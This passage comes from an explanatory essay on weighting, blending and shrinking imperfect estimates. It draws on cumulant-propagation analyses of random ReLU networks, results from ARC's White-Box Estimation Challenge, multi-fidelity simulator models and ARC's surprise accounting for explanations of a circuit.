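To measure the errors, Wu and colleagues varied the width from 4 to 256, the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12 and $K$ from 1 to 4, with five sets of random weights. They ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network to get the true averages. They report errors on a scale where an average over $N$ random inputs has a mean squared error of $1/N$.

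In wide networks of a fixed depth, the error is proportional to $1/n^K$. Wu and colleagues proved that it falls at least this fast for activation functions that are polynomials, and the measured errors for the ReLU follow the same pattern. Doubling the width halves the error for $K=1$ and divides it by 16 for $K=4$. The cost also rises with $K$. For comparison, running a single input takes about $2n^2L$ arithmetic operations:

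| $K$ | Finest statistics tracked | Error in wide networks | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averages | $1/n$ | $4n^2L$ |
| 2 | Covariances of pairs | $1/n^2$ | $7n^3L$ |
| 3 | Cumulants of trios | $1/n^3$ | $30n^3L^2$ |
| 4 | Cumulants of sets of four | $1/n^4$ | $24n^4L^2$ |

An analysis with $K=1$ takes about as much computation as running two inputs, and one with $K=2$ takes as much as running several hundred at a width of 256. A fair test compares each analysis with sampling that uses the same amount of computation. At a width of 256, the compressed methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, $K=4$ is a worse use of computation than sampling, though this does not mean it is less accurate than $K=3$.

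The measured error grows roughly in proportion to $L^K$ in deep networks, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most $c_K(L/n)^K$, where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. If the true error is near this bound, that would explain why depth hurts the higher orders most. Going from $K=3$ to $K=4$ multiplies the computation by about $0.8n$ and, apart from the change in the constant, divides the error by $n/L$. Using that much more computation for sampling would divide the sampling error by $0.8n$. So $K=4$ gets worse relative to sampling in proportion to the depth, although at any fixed depth it would again do better than sampling in a wide enough network.

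In narrow networks, raising $K$ can make the estimate worse. With 12 hidden layers and a width of 16, for example, $L/n$ is 0.75, so each extra order contributes only a factor of 0.75, which a larger constant can outweigh. The published charts stop at an error of 10, ten times the error from running one random input, and some errors in narrow, deep networks were too large to fit.

The details of a finer analysis also have to be correct. When Wu and colleagues removed two adjustments, one of which calculates each neuron's variance separately from the covariances, the error no longer fell as width increased, at any order. Errors in different parts of a calculation can offset each other. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) found that replacing the covariances in a $K=2$ calculation with the true ones made its final estimates worse.

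All these results are for random weights. Training could make particular higher-order statistics much more important, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, and the method cannot yet identify which ones to track.

### Reliability without sampling variance

Narrowing a reference class usually lowers the bias and raises the variance. Raising $K$ doesn't raise the variance, because cumulant propagation is deterministic given the weights. Its sampling variance is zero at every $K$, so its mean squared error for a given network is all squared bias.

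It would be a mistake to trust the finest analysis completely, even though setting $\sigma^2$ to zero in the normal model gives the specific estimate a weight of 1. The model assumes that this estimate is centred on the truth and differs from it only by chance, whereas a $K=2$ analysis of a particular network is off by a fixed amount that repeating the analysis won't reveal.

Wu and colleagues saw this difference in practice when they trained a small network to imitate another. Ordinary training uses sampled estimates, whose random errors partly cancel over many steps. They instead used $K=2$ estimates, which have bias but no variance, and a bias can push every step in the same wrong direction. Training worked, but slightly less efficiently than with the ordinary method, and they suggest the bias as one possible reason.

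We can still treat a fixed error as uncertain. Hankin (2005), in *Introducing BACCO, an R Bundle for Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Output*, asks the reader to imagine waiting for a long computer run to finish. The program and its inputs already determine the result, but the person waiting does not know it and can reasonably describe it with a probability distribution. Similarly, the weights determine the error of a $K=2$ estimate, but a researcher who has the estimate does not know its error.

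To learn how large such errors tend to be, the researcher runs the analysis on a collection of networks whose true averages are known, subtracts each estimate from the truth, and averages the squared errors. This average takes the place of $\sigma^2$. It describes a reference class of networks, so the reference class problem returns. Errors from networks with four hidden layers are a poor guide to errors from one with twelve, and errors from random networks may be no guide at all to errors from a trained one.

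A researcher can make new random networks with very little computation, whereas the hospital cannot create new classes of patients. Only finding the networks' true averages takes a lot of computation. A reference value estimated from just a million inputs has a mean squared error of one-millionth. That is accurate enough for testing a crude analysis, but it is ten times as large as the error of an analysis accurate to one ten-millionth. To measure that smaller error, the researcher would have to subtract the noise in the reference values, as the hospital did when it estimated $\tau^2$, and would need a great many networks to estimate the remainder.

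### When there is nothing to shrink

A large average error does not by itself mean that shrinkage will help. Let $T$ be the true value for a network, $x$ the estimate and $e=T-x$ the error. Suppose the researcher has many such pairs and fits the best straight line for predicting $T$ from $x$. Its slope is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(T,x)}{\text{Var}(x)}=\frac{\text{Cov}(x+e,\,x)}{\text{Var}(x)}=1+\frac{\text{Cov}(e,x)}{\text{Var}(x)}.$$

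Shrinkage is appropriate when the slope is below 1, because the highest estimates tend to be too high and the lowest too low. For the hospital, an observed rate is the true rate plus luck, so $e$ is minus the luck. The covariance of $e$ with $x$ is $-\sigma^2$, and the variance of $x$ is $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. The slope is therefore $1-\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)=\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is the specific weight from the normal model.

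If the error is uncorrelated with the estimate, the slope is 1 and the estimate should not be shrunk. For example, if twenty dice lie under a cloth and we uncover ten that add up to 42, the best estimate of the total is $42+35=77$, because each hidden die averages 3.5. This estimate has a typical error of more than five points. Moving it toward 70, the average total for twenty dice, would still make it less accurate on average, because the error comes entirely from the hidden dice, which are independent of the visible ones. Going halfway to 70 every time would raise the mean squared error from 29 to 36.

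An analysis of a network may give estimates that are far from perfect and still need no shrinkage, if it correctly calculates some contributions to the output and the ones it leaves out are unrelated to them. For instance, 504aldo's *Everything we tried*, from a 2026 contest on random networks, reports that the remaining errors of a $K=3$ method had correlations below 0.09 with the final-layer features the entrant tested, and that corrections based on those features gained almost nothing.

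But the slope can differ from 1 even when the calculation involves no chance. If an approximation exaggerates the differences between networks, the slope is below 1, and its estimates need shrinking just as much as noisy ones do. If it understates them, the slope is above 1, and the researcher should move the estimates away from the average. A constant offset is a separate error. If every estimate is too low by the same amount, the researcher should add that amount.

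These slopes correspond to the three cases of the formula for two estimates with related errors. If the general estimate is the average true value and the specific estimates are right on average, then $C = A+\text{Cov}(e,x)$, where $A$ is again the mean squared error of the specific estimates and $C$ is the average product of the specific and general errors. A slope below 1 therefore means that $C$ is less than $A$, so the general estimate has a positive weight. For the dice, $A$ and $C$ are both 29, so the general estimate of 70 has no weight.

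### Blending two orders

A researcher who has run both $K=2$ and $K=3$ can use the coarser $K=2$ analysis as the general estimate instead of an overall average. The two analyses are likely to share errors, because both start from bell curves and leave out nearly all of the fourth-order statistics. Whether to give the $K=2$ analysis any weight depends on how the correction from $K=2$ to $K=3$ relates to the error that remains at $K=3$.

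Let $d$ be that correction, the $K=3$ estimate minus the $K=2$ estimate. The error of the $K=2$ estimate is then the error of the $K=3$ estimate, $e$, plus $d$. Multiplying the two errors and averaging gives

$$C=A+\text{the average of } e\times d.$$

When the correction tends to overshoot, $e$ and $d$ have opposite signs, $C$ is less than $A$, and a blend of the two orders is better than either alone. For example, the series $1-\frac12+\frac13-\frac14+\dots$ sums to about 0.693. Its first three terms sum to 0.833 and its first four to 0.583. The average of these two partial sums is 0.708, which is closer to the total than either.

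When the correction tends to stop short, $C$ is greater than $A$ and the coarser estimate has a negative weight. For example, the series $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots$ adds up to 1. The first two terms give 0.75 and the first three give 0.875, so the third term covers only half of the remaining distance, and adding it again gives exactly 1. The tiny network's correction also stopped short, lowering the estimate from 0.33 at $K=1$ to 0.25 at $K=2$, when the true value was 0.18.

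In the intermediate case, the correction is unrelated to what remains, as when we uncover a few more dice. $C$ then equals $A$, and the researcher should use $K=3$ alone. This would apply if the third-order statistics of random networks did not help predict the effect of the fourth-order ones. That is a natural starting assumption, but the researcher should test it.

Suppose the mean squared error is 1 for $K=3$ and 100 for $K=2$. The best blend depends on the correlation between their errors:

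| Correlation of the errors | Weight on $K=2$ | Reduction in error compared with $K=3$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 32% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 18% |
| 0.9 | −0.10 | 77% |

The weights on $K=2$ are small throughout. If $r$ is the square root of $A/B$, here 0.1, the weight lies between $-r/(1-r)$ and $r/(1+r)$ for any correlation. In wide networks $A/B$ is proportional to $1/n$, so as the width grows, the weight approaches zero and the best blend approaches the finer analysis alone.

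As the last row shows, a small weight can still be useful, but only if its sign is right. Using the weight of −0.10 when the correlation is zero would more than double the error compared with using $K=3$ alone. The mean squared error for each order gives $A$ and $B$, but finding $C$ requires running both analyses on the same networks and comparing their errors one by one.

In a narrow network where raising $K$ makes the analysis worse, $A$ is larger than $B$, and the same formula gives the coarser analysis more than half the weight. The finer analysis usually deserves more trust, but we have to establish this from its accuracy on similar networks.

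### Kennedy and O'Hagan's two simulators

Engineers have long combined coarse and fine calculations in this way. An oil company may have a detailed simulator of a reservoir that takes hours to run and a simplified one that takes minutes. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, proposed a statistical model that links the two. For a setting $z$ of the simulator's inputs,

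$$\text{fine}(z)=\rho\times\text{coarse}(z)+\delta(z).$$

The factor $\rho$ rescales the coarse output, and $\delta$ is a correction that varies with the setting. The model treats both the coarse output and the correction as *Gaussian processes*, which are probability distributions over whole curves or surfaces. In the usual version, nearby settings probably have similar values, so a few known values help us predict those around them. The model also assumes that once we know the coarse output at a setting, we can learn nothing more about the fine output there from coarse outputs elsewhere.

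The user runs the coarse simulator at many settings and the fine one at a few of them, then uses the settings with both outputs to estimate how the two are related. At other settings, the user predicts the fine output by multiplying the coarse output by $\rho$ and adding an interpolated correction. If the coarse simulator wasn't run at a setting, its output is interpolated too. With more than two simulators, the user can start with the coarsest and repeat the process for each finer one, much as the hospital worked down through its nested classes. Climate scientists still use the model, for example in *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026).

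*Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (Le Gratiet, 2012) gives the example of a simulator of turbulence in mixing gases. A run takes 8 minutes with a fine grid and 15 seconds with a coarse one. Le Gratiet made 5 fine runs and 25 coarse ones; the coarse runs together took less time than a single fine run. He then compared the predictions with 175 further fine runs. For one output, the rate at which turbulence dies away, the typical error was 0.133 using the fine runs alone and 0.038 using both kinds.

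The factor $\rho$ is the slope from the previous derivation, with the fine output as the truth and the coarse output as the estimate. Le Gratiet estimated it at 0.92, with a constant correction of 0.74. A coarse output of 8.84, about the average, therefore becomes 8.87, and one a full unit higher becomes 9.79. This shrinks the coarse output slightly, even though it has no sampling variance. However, the slope was estimated from only five pairs of runs, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.2, so its true value could well be 1.

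The example also shows how easily a researcher can misjudge reliability. Le Gratiet hid each of the five fine runs in turn and predicted it from the rest. The typical error was 0.005 when the coarse output at the same setting was still available, and 0.10 when that was hidden too. For the 175 new settings it was 0.038, so the first check had understated the error by a factor of about eight.

When both simulators have run at a setting, the model uses only the fine output there. This is the narrowest-class rule, and it is correct because the fine output is by definition what the user wants to know. But a $K=3$ analysis only approximates what the user wants to know, though it does so better than $K=2$. For networks, the equivalent of the fine simulator is a very large sample of inputs, and cumulant propagation at any order is a coarse simulator.

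A researcher could therefore estimate $\rho$ and the average correction from a few networks with large samples, then apply them to a new network of the same shape. Interpolating the correction would be much harder. Simulator settings that are close together probably have similar corrections, but two independently drawn random networks are hardly ever close in this sense.

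## Experiments with weighted estimates on random networks

In June 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which offered prizes for better ways to estimate the average behaviour of random networks. Several entrants combined imperfect estimates and published how well different weightings worked. Most of them blended an estimate from analysing the network's weights with one from sampled inputs. The contest produced much less evidence about blending estimates from a finer and a coarser analysis.

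### The contest and its scoring

An entrant's program receives the weights of a random ReLU network and has to estimate each neuron's average activation over random inputs, measured after the ReLU. The organisers compare the estimates for the last hidden layer with averages over a billion inputs. They then adjust the mean squared error for the amount of computation:

$$\text{score}=\text{mean squared error}\times\max\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{computation used}}{\text{budget}}\right).$$

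Lower scores are better. According to AIcrowd's *problem setup*, a program that exceeds the budget on a network is treated as if it had predicted zero for every neuron.

The minimum multiplier of 0.1 lets entrants use up to a tenth of the budget without penalty. Beyond that, a change helps only if it cuts the error by a larger factor than it increases the computation. Plain sampling gains nothing from using more than a tenth of the budget, because doubling the number of inputs halves the error but doubles the multiplier.

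The networks changed between the two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 32 | 16 |
| Depth divided by width | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Budget, in arithmetic operations | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Inputs that the full budget could run | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Prizes | $50,000 | $100,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give cumulant propagation a better chance. This change fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture that the method's error depends on depth divided by width.

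Phase 1 closed in August 2026. On 18 August, jamesrahenry (2026) noted in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* that the results on held-out networks were still pending. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October. A participant wrote on the contest forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but AIcrowd does not seem to have published final results for either phase by early December. The figures below therefore come from public networks, development networks or the public leaderboard. Entrants could adjust their programs after seeing these scores, so some figures may slightly overstate performance.

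The errors below are in millionths because they are small. They are mean squared errors before the adjustment for computation, unless labeled as scores.

### A fixed blend of analysis and sampling

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a Phase 2 entry that gives 75% of the weight to covariance propagation, which is cumulant propagation with $K=2$, and 25% to sampling. The sampling part runs about 4,000 inputs. The program draws them in opposite pairs and adjusts them so that their averages and covariances match those of the whole input distribution. The results on 100 networks were:

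| Method | Error (millionths) | Share of budget used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | 4.05 | 2.4% | $4.05\times10^{-7}$ |
| Sampling | 10.74 | about 7% | $1.07\times10^{-6}$ |
| Blend | 3.04 | 9.3% | $3.04\times10^{-7}$ |

The blend cut the error of the analysis by a quarter, although sampling alone was 2.7 times as inaccurate as the analysis. The errors of the two methods had a correlation of only 0.038. From this we can recompute the best weight with the formula for two estimates with related errors. The average product of the errors is

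$$C=0.0382\times\sqrt{4.05\times10.74}=0.25,$$

and the best weight on covariance propagation is

$$\frac{10.74-0.25}{4.05+10.74-2\times0.25}=\frac{10.49}{14.29}=0.734.$$

This agrees with the entrant's own calculation. If the errors were completely unrelated, the weight would be 0.726, so the small correlation hardly matters.

One would expect a low correlation, because the sampling error depends on which inputs the program happens to draw, while the error of the analysis comes from its approximations and would be the same for any draw. The entrant considers this explanation plausible but did not test it separately. If the errors are unrelated, the calculation is the same as in the hospital example, with the sampled average in place of the rate among the ten patients and the covariance propagation estimate in place of the rate for the broad class.

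The exact weight matters little. The entrant chose 0.75 before seeing the full results, and the error was only 0.1% higher than with the best single weight. Any weight between 0.47 and 1 would have beaten covariance propagation alone. Choosing the best weight for each network, which would require knowing the true averages, would have lowered the error by only another 1.7%. Small tests were less reliable. The blend's improvement was 32% on the first eight networks, compared with 25% on all 100.

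The improvement also depends on the scoring rule. Both methods used less than a tenth of the budget, so they had the same multiplier. If the contest had counted all computation, the blend's score would have been three times as bad as covariance propagation's, because the blend used four times as much computation.

Sampling also helps less when it is combined with a more accurate analysis. 504aldo entered a $K=3$ method that includes part of the fourth order and had an error of 0.0213 millionths. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, the best weight on the sampling method in the table would be about 0.2%, which would lower the error by the same percentage but increase the computation by more than a quarter. 504aldo also tried more sophisticated combinations with sampling and estimated that they would need to reduce the sampling variance at least 33-fold to be worthwhile, but the best available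 method reduced it 1.5-fold.

### The same analysis in deeper networks

Covariance propagation should get much less weight in Phase 1 than the 73% it had in the Phase 2 blend. Its Phase 1 error was 83.7 millionths, compared with 4.18 millionths for the sampling method in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*. If those errors are unrelated, the best weight on covariance propagation is $4.18/(4.18+83.7)$, or about 5%.

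*A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) describes submission 317660, which illustrates the effect of too large a weight. The submission runs about 5,500 inputs through the first 31 layers and records the mean and covariance of the activations. It then moves these estimates part of the way toward those from covariance propagation and uses the result to calculate the means in the last layer.

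With no movement of the averages, the error was 9.9 millionths. A 10% movement toward the analysis lowered it to 8.4, but a 40% movement raised it to 15.7. The blending formula predicts roughly this pattern from the errors of the two methods used alone, if we assume that the errors are unrelated:

| Movement toward the analysis | Predicted error (millionths) | Measured error (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
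| 0% | | 9.9 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 16.9 | 15.7 |
| 100% (covariance propagation) | | 83.7 |

The comparison is approximate, because the program always moved the covariances by 10% and the last row comes from a separate method. Still, it explains why a light pull helped and a heavy one hurt. At 40%, the blend includes 16% of the squared error of the analysis, which is more than the whole error of sampling. After improving the sampling, the entrant reduced the pull on the averages to 5%. The formula also gives a lighter pull when sampling is more accurate, although this change made little difference.

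The entrant also tried pulling the sampled averages toward the analysis after every layer, hoping to reduce the sampling noise before it built up. This made the error four to nine times worse, at 31.2 millionths with a 5% pull per layer and 72.6 millionths with a 20% pull.

A simple calculation suggests why. Moving a number 5% of the remaining distance toward a target 31 times takes it 80% of the way there, and 20% steps take it practically all the way. This is only a rough guide, because every layer of a real network adds new errors. Still, the error with 20% steps was close to the 83.7 millionths of covariance propagation alone, so the program had in effect replaced its samples with the analysis.

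The hospital could safely shrink its estimates several times through nested classes because each class added different patients. Shrinking a network's estimates at every layer reuses the same analysis each time, so the bias of that analysis accumulates.

### How an inaccurate centre limits a correction

Liston's *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* uses an analysis to judge how unrepresentative a particular sample is. Suppose a neuron in layer 22 has a higher average activation in the sample than over all possible inputs. The sample then contains too many inputs that activate this neuron strongly, which also affects the averages in the last layer. If we knew the neuron's true average, we could calculate the excess and subtract its effect from the last layer's averages.

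The true average is unknown, so the program uses an analytic estimate of it, called the *centre*. The gap between the sampled average and the centre contains both the sampling error, which we want to remove, and the error of the centre. Subtracting the effect of the whole gap therefore removes some sampling error but adds some bias.

Let $\gamma$ be the strength of the correction, the share of this effect that the program subtracts. Let $V$ be the mean square of the layer-22 sampling error after it has been carried forward to the last layer, and let $H$ be the same quantity for the error of the centre. Let $S$ be the average product of the carried-forward sampling error and the actual sampling error in the last layer. If the sampling errors average zero, the mean squared error is

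$$\text{error without correction}-2\gamma S+\gamma^2(V+H),$$

which is lowest at

$$\gamma=\frac{S}{V+H}.$$

With a perfect centre, $H$ is zero and the best strength is $S/V$. An inaccurate centre makes the best strength smaller.

Liston tested corrections from three different layers on 30 Phase 1 networks. One version used the analytic centre, and the other used an almost exact centre that would not be available in the contest. Without a correction, the error was 1.93 millionths. With one, it was:

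| Layer used for the correction | Analytic centre | Almost exact centre |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| 18 | 1.85 | 1.36 |
| 24 | 1.90 | 1.06 |

Later layers predict the error in the last layer better because fewer layers separate them. With an almost exact centre, the correction from layer 24 removed 45% of the error. But the analysis becomes less accurate with depth, so the benefit with the analytic centre fell from 7% at layer 13 to 2% at layer 24.

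Liston then trained a small neural network to correct the analytic centre at layer 22. In a later test on 20 networks, Liston compared the corrected and uncorrected centres at several strengths. Since the error formula is a parabola in $\gamma$, we can also use the three published results for each combination to estimate where its lowest point lies:

| Inputs | Centre | Best strength tested | Lowest point of the parabola | Error at the best strength tested (millionths) |
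|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Analytic | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 30,000 | Analytic with learned correction | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 60,000 | Analytic | 0 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 60,000 | Analytic with learned correction | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The parabolas for the corrected centre come from strengths of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, but they also match the measured error at zero strength almost exactly. This suggests the formula describes the experiment well.

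With a better centre, the best correction was five to seven times as strong. Doubling the number of inputs lowered the best strength, because it halved the sampling variance but didn't change the centre's error. For the same reason, the hospital relies less on its general estimate as a class gains records.

A better centre can also take too much computation. In an earlier version with a correction at layer 8, a more accurate analysis reduced the error by 29.5% but raised the computation from 32% to 53% of the budget. The extra computation made the score 17% worse, so Liston went back to the simpler analysis.

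Liston's learned correction takes five of its 16 inputs from the same sample whose error it is meant to remove, so the corrected centre partly depends on that sample's random error. In a test with eight samples for each of 48 networks, the gap at layer 22 could explain 67% of the last layer's sampling variance before the learned correction, but only 43% afterwards. Averaging the learned correction over all eight samples lowered the error by a further 23%, but a contest program does not have those extra samples.

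Submission 317660 uses a regression to predict its remaining error, partly from the gaps between sampled and analytic figures. The regression was first fitted to gaps with almost no sampling noise. It removed 60% of the bias under those conditions, but in actual use it raised the error to 9.1 millionths, compared with 6.1 without the regression. Refitting it to gaps as noisy as those in actual use reduced the error to 5.0 millionths.

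Noisy gaps need shrinking, and the regression can learn by how much only if its training data contain the same amount of noise.

### Multiplying by 0.992

*Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* (pscamillo, 2026) compared covariance propagation with the true averages for 100 Phase 1 networks and found that the method's estimates were usually about 0.8% too high. Multiplying every estimate by about 0.992 reduced the error from 83.7 to 25.9 millionths. This correction was one of the simplest improvements in the contest and used no sampling, and a regression with 15 features did no better.

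The number does not depend much on which networks are used to estimate it. pscamillo repeatedly fitted it to 80 of the networks and tested it on the other 20. The fitted value was always close to 0.9921, and the error on the test networks fell by a factor of 2.7 to 3.6.

In form, this is shrinkage toward zero with a specific weight of 0.992. But it does not do what shrinkage did for the hospital, which was to allow for luck in small samples. We can check this by calculating how much shrinkage random errors would justify. The write-up of submission 317660 reports that predicting zero for every neuron gives a mean squared error of about 0.91, so this is also the mean square of the true averages. If covariance propagation had random errors unrelated to the true averages, the best multiplier would be

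$$\frac{0.91}{0.91+0.0000837}\approx0.9999.$$

The actual multiplier is more than 80 times as far from 1. Nearly all of the improvement comes from removing a consistent overestimate. Estimates that are 0.79% too high, with a mean square of about 0.92, add $0.0079^2\times0.92$, or 57 millionths, to the error, and the multiplier reduced the error by 58 millionths.

The bias is a constant percentage of the estimate rather than a fixed amount. Multiplying by 0.992 lowers an estimate of 2 by 0.016 but an estimate of 0.1 by only 0.0008. Activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so the multiplier lowers every nonzero estimate, whereas shrinkage toward the average neuron would raise those below average. The multiplier is best described as recalibration, like correcting a ruler whose markings are slightly too close together.

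The best multiplier for an individual network ranged from 0.986 to 1.001, with a standard deviation of 0.0027. Using 0.992 for every network is full merging, and it makes the estimates worse for a network whose best multiplier is 1.001. A researcher could instead estimate each network's multiplier from a sample of inputs and shrink it toward 0.992. However, differences between networks account for only about 7 of the remaining 26 millionths of error, so this could remove at most about a quarter of it.

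The multiplier is also specific to a class of networks. pscamillo found that the best value is 1 in the first layer and falls gradually with depth to about 0.992. The bias is smaller in wider networks, and the scale of the random weights does not affect it. Using 0.992 on the wider, shallower networks of Phase 2 would probably overcorrect.

pscamillo also compared the corrected $K=2$ estimates with $K=3$ on 12 networks of the Phase 1 shape. The average errors were 33 millionths for corrected $K=2$ and 46 for $K=3$, which took about 500 times as much computation. The corrected $K=2$ estimate was closer on 8 of the 12 networks.

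This is only weak evidence that corrected $K=2$ is more accurate. If the methods were equally good, corrected $K=2$ would win at least 8 of 12 comparisons about 19% of the time. Also, $K=2$ had a multiplier fitted to networks of this kind, while $K=3$ was left uncorrected. $K=3$ may have a scale bias too. The comparison does show that an order's uncorrected error is a poor basis for choosing its weight, since part of that error may be easy to remove.

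### Blending a finer analysis with a coarser one

No one seems to have published a test of a weighted average of the final estimates from two orders of cumulant propagation. But some entrants compared a finer analysis with a coarser one, or changed the strength of a finer correction within the calculation. Their results give some idea of what a direct test might find.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the mean squared errors of the finer and coarser estimates, and let $D$ be the average squared difference between the two estimates. Since $D=A+B-2C$, a blend that gives the finer estimate a weight of $w$ has a mean squared error of

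$$wA+(1-w)B-w(1-w)D.$$

The first two terms add up to the weighted average of the separate errors, and the last is the gain from blending. This form is convenient because a researcher can calculate $D$ for any network without knowing the true averages.

*Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* reports that, before trying to blend covariance propagation with sampling, the entrant added a second-order term to the method's step for carrying covariances through a ReLU. On the one network tested, this raised the error from 5.57 to 5.64 millionths, and the entrant dropped the term.

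But the two versions were almost equally accurate, which is when blending is most likely to help. An equal blend would have an error of $5.60-D/4$ millionths, so it would beat the simpler version if $D$ exceeded about 0.13. That requires the typical difference between the two estimates to exceed only about 16% of their typical error. The write-up does not give $D$, but it notes that a weaker version of the correction might still help.

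One network is also too few to show that the extra term does harm. For submission 317660, another entrant included all the higher terms of the same series and reduced the error of covariance propagation by 6.5% on 100 Phase 1 networks. A preliminary test on five networks had given the opposite result. But the exact formulas that pscamillo tried for pairs of neurons did no better than the simpler method and took 6.5 times as much computation.

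504aldo came closest to testing a partial correction. Adding an approximate fourth-order part to a $K=3$ method roughly halved its error on eight Phase 2 networks. Scaling that part by 0.9 throughout the calculation reduced the error by a further 0.2%, while scaling it by 1.1 raised the error by 2.3%.

A parabola through these results has its lowest point at about 94% of the original strength, where the error would be only 0.4% lower than at full strength. It also predicts that removing the fourth-order part would raise the error by 93%, and the measured increase was 88%. In this case, the finer correction should have nearly its full weight. But the experiment changed the strength at every layer instead of blending two final estimates, so the best weight for a blend of the outputs could be different.

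A finer analysis can also increase the error if it is incomplete. When 504aldo applied the fourth-order terms at each ReLU but did not let them influence the third-order statistics, the error more than doubled, from 0.042 to 0.092 millionths.

The published errors also limit the best weight on a coarser estimate. On the leaderboard, covariance propagation had an error of 3.93 millionths, about 185 times that of 504aldo's method. The best weight on covariance propagation therefore lies between −8% and 7%, whatever the correlation between the two methods' errors. The published results are not enough to determine whether that weight is positive or negative.

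The 12 networks on which pscamillo compared corrected $K=2$ with $K=3$ would be a better place to test a blend, because the two estimates have similar errors, 33 and 46 millionths. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best blend gives 58% of the weight to $K=2$ and has an error of 19 millionths. With a correlation of 0.5, its error is 28 millionths, and with a correlation of about 0.85, the best blend is $K=2$ alone. Above that, $K=3$ gets a negative weight.

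Finding out which of these is true would take little computation. At the 78 seconds per network that pscamillo reports for $K=3$, all 100 public networks would take just over two hours. The true averages for those networks are already available, so a researcher could choose the weight using half of them and test it on the rest.

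## Weighting, merging or selecting explanations

A weighted average combines the numbers that two analyses produce but leaves out the reasoning behind them, which is often available in full for a neural network. Researchers with several explanations of one network can instead merge the reasoning into a single estimate or use only the best explanation.

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) argue for merging explanations. They want an algorithm, which they call a *heuristic estimator*, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns one best guess based on all of them. The estimator would treat two events as independent until an argument relates them, and then revise the guess. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares merging arguments in this way to pooling the views of several observers.

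Selecting requires a score. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes one that measures, in bits, how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one. The score is

$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

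Lower totals are better. The first term counts the patterns in the network that hold by coincidence, so a complicated explanation's complexity has to be justified.

### One circuit, three methods

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves have the same layout and receive the same eight true-or-false inputs. A final OR gate outputs TRUE if either half does. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

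Someone who notices only the final OR gate would treat the circuit's two halves as coin flips and predict TRUE for 75% of inputs. But the circuit has two other patterns. Where the inputs enter, a NOT gate appears in exactly one half, while deeper in, the NOT gates match. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa.

Suppose one researcher notices the NOT pattern and another notices the AND/OR pattern. The NOT pattern makes the halves slightly anticorrelated, which raises the estimate to 78.1%. The AND/OR pattern alone leaves it at 75%, because without knowing the NOT gates we can't tell whether the halves tend to agree or disagree. An ordinary average of the two estimates must lie between 75% and 78.1%.

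Merging the two arguments gives 100%, because together the patterns make the bottom half the exact negation of the top half, so one half is always true. To reach 100% by weighting the two estimates, 78.1% and 75%, the researchers would have to use weights of 8 and −7, and the estimates give no reason to choose those weights.

The surprise scores are as follows. ARC gives all of them except the one for the AND/OR pattern alone, which follows from the same costs:

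| Explanation | Estimate | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 75% | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| OR gate and AND/OR pattern | 75% | 8 | 106.25 | 114.25 |
| OR gate and NOT pattern | 78.1% | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All patterns | 100% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Selection picks the last row by a wide margin, but only if someone has already combined the patterns. A search that added one pattern at a time would reject the AND/OR pattern at first, because it uses seven bits and explains nothing by itself.

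The scores can also supply weights. If we read them as probabilities, each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, and the full explanation gets practically all the weight. If nobody had found that explanation, the NOT pattern would get 51% of the weight and the plain OR gate 49%, for an estimate of 76.6%. Selecting only the NOT pattern would give 78.1%, based on a difference of 0.08 bits. The Akaike criterion produced the same kind of jump for the anaemic patients.

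Surprise accounting is limited as a tool for prediction because the remaining surprise depends on what the circuit actually does. A researcher can score explanations of known behaviour, such as a network's low error in training, but can't directly score explanations of an unknown failure rate.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes a ten-parameter network that picks the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation of its accuracy takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 for comparisons between coefficients, and 22 for two pairs of nearly equal coefficients. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, which would leave nothing more to explain. In practice, though, ARC now focuses on the mean squared error an estimate achieves for a given amount of computation.

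### Merging numbers and merging arguments

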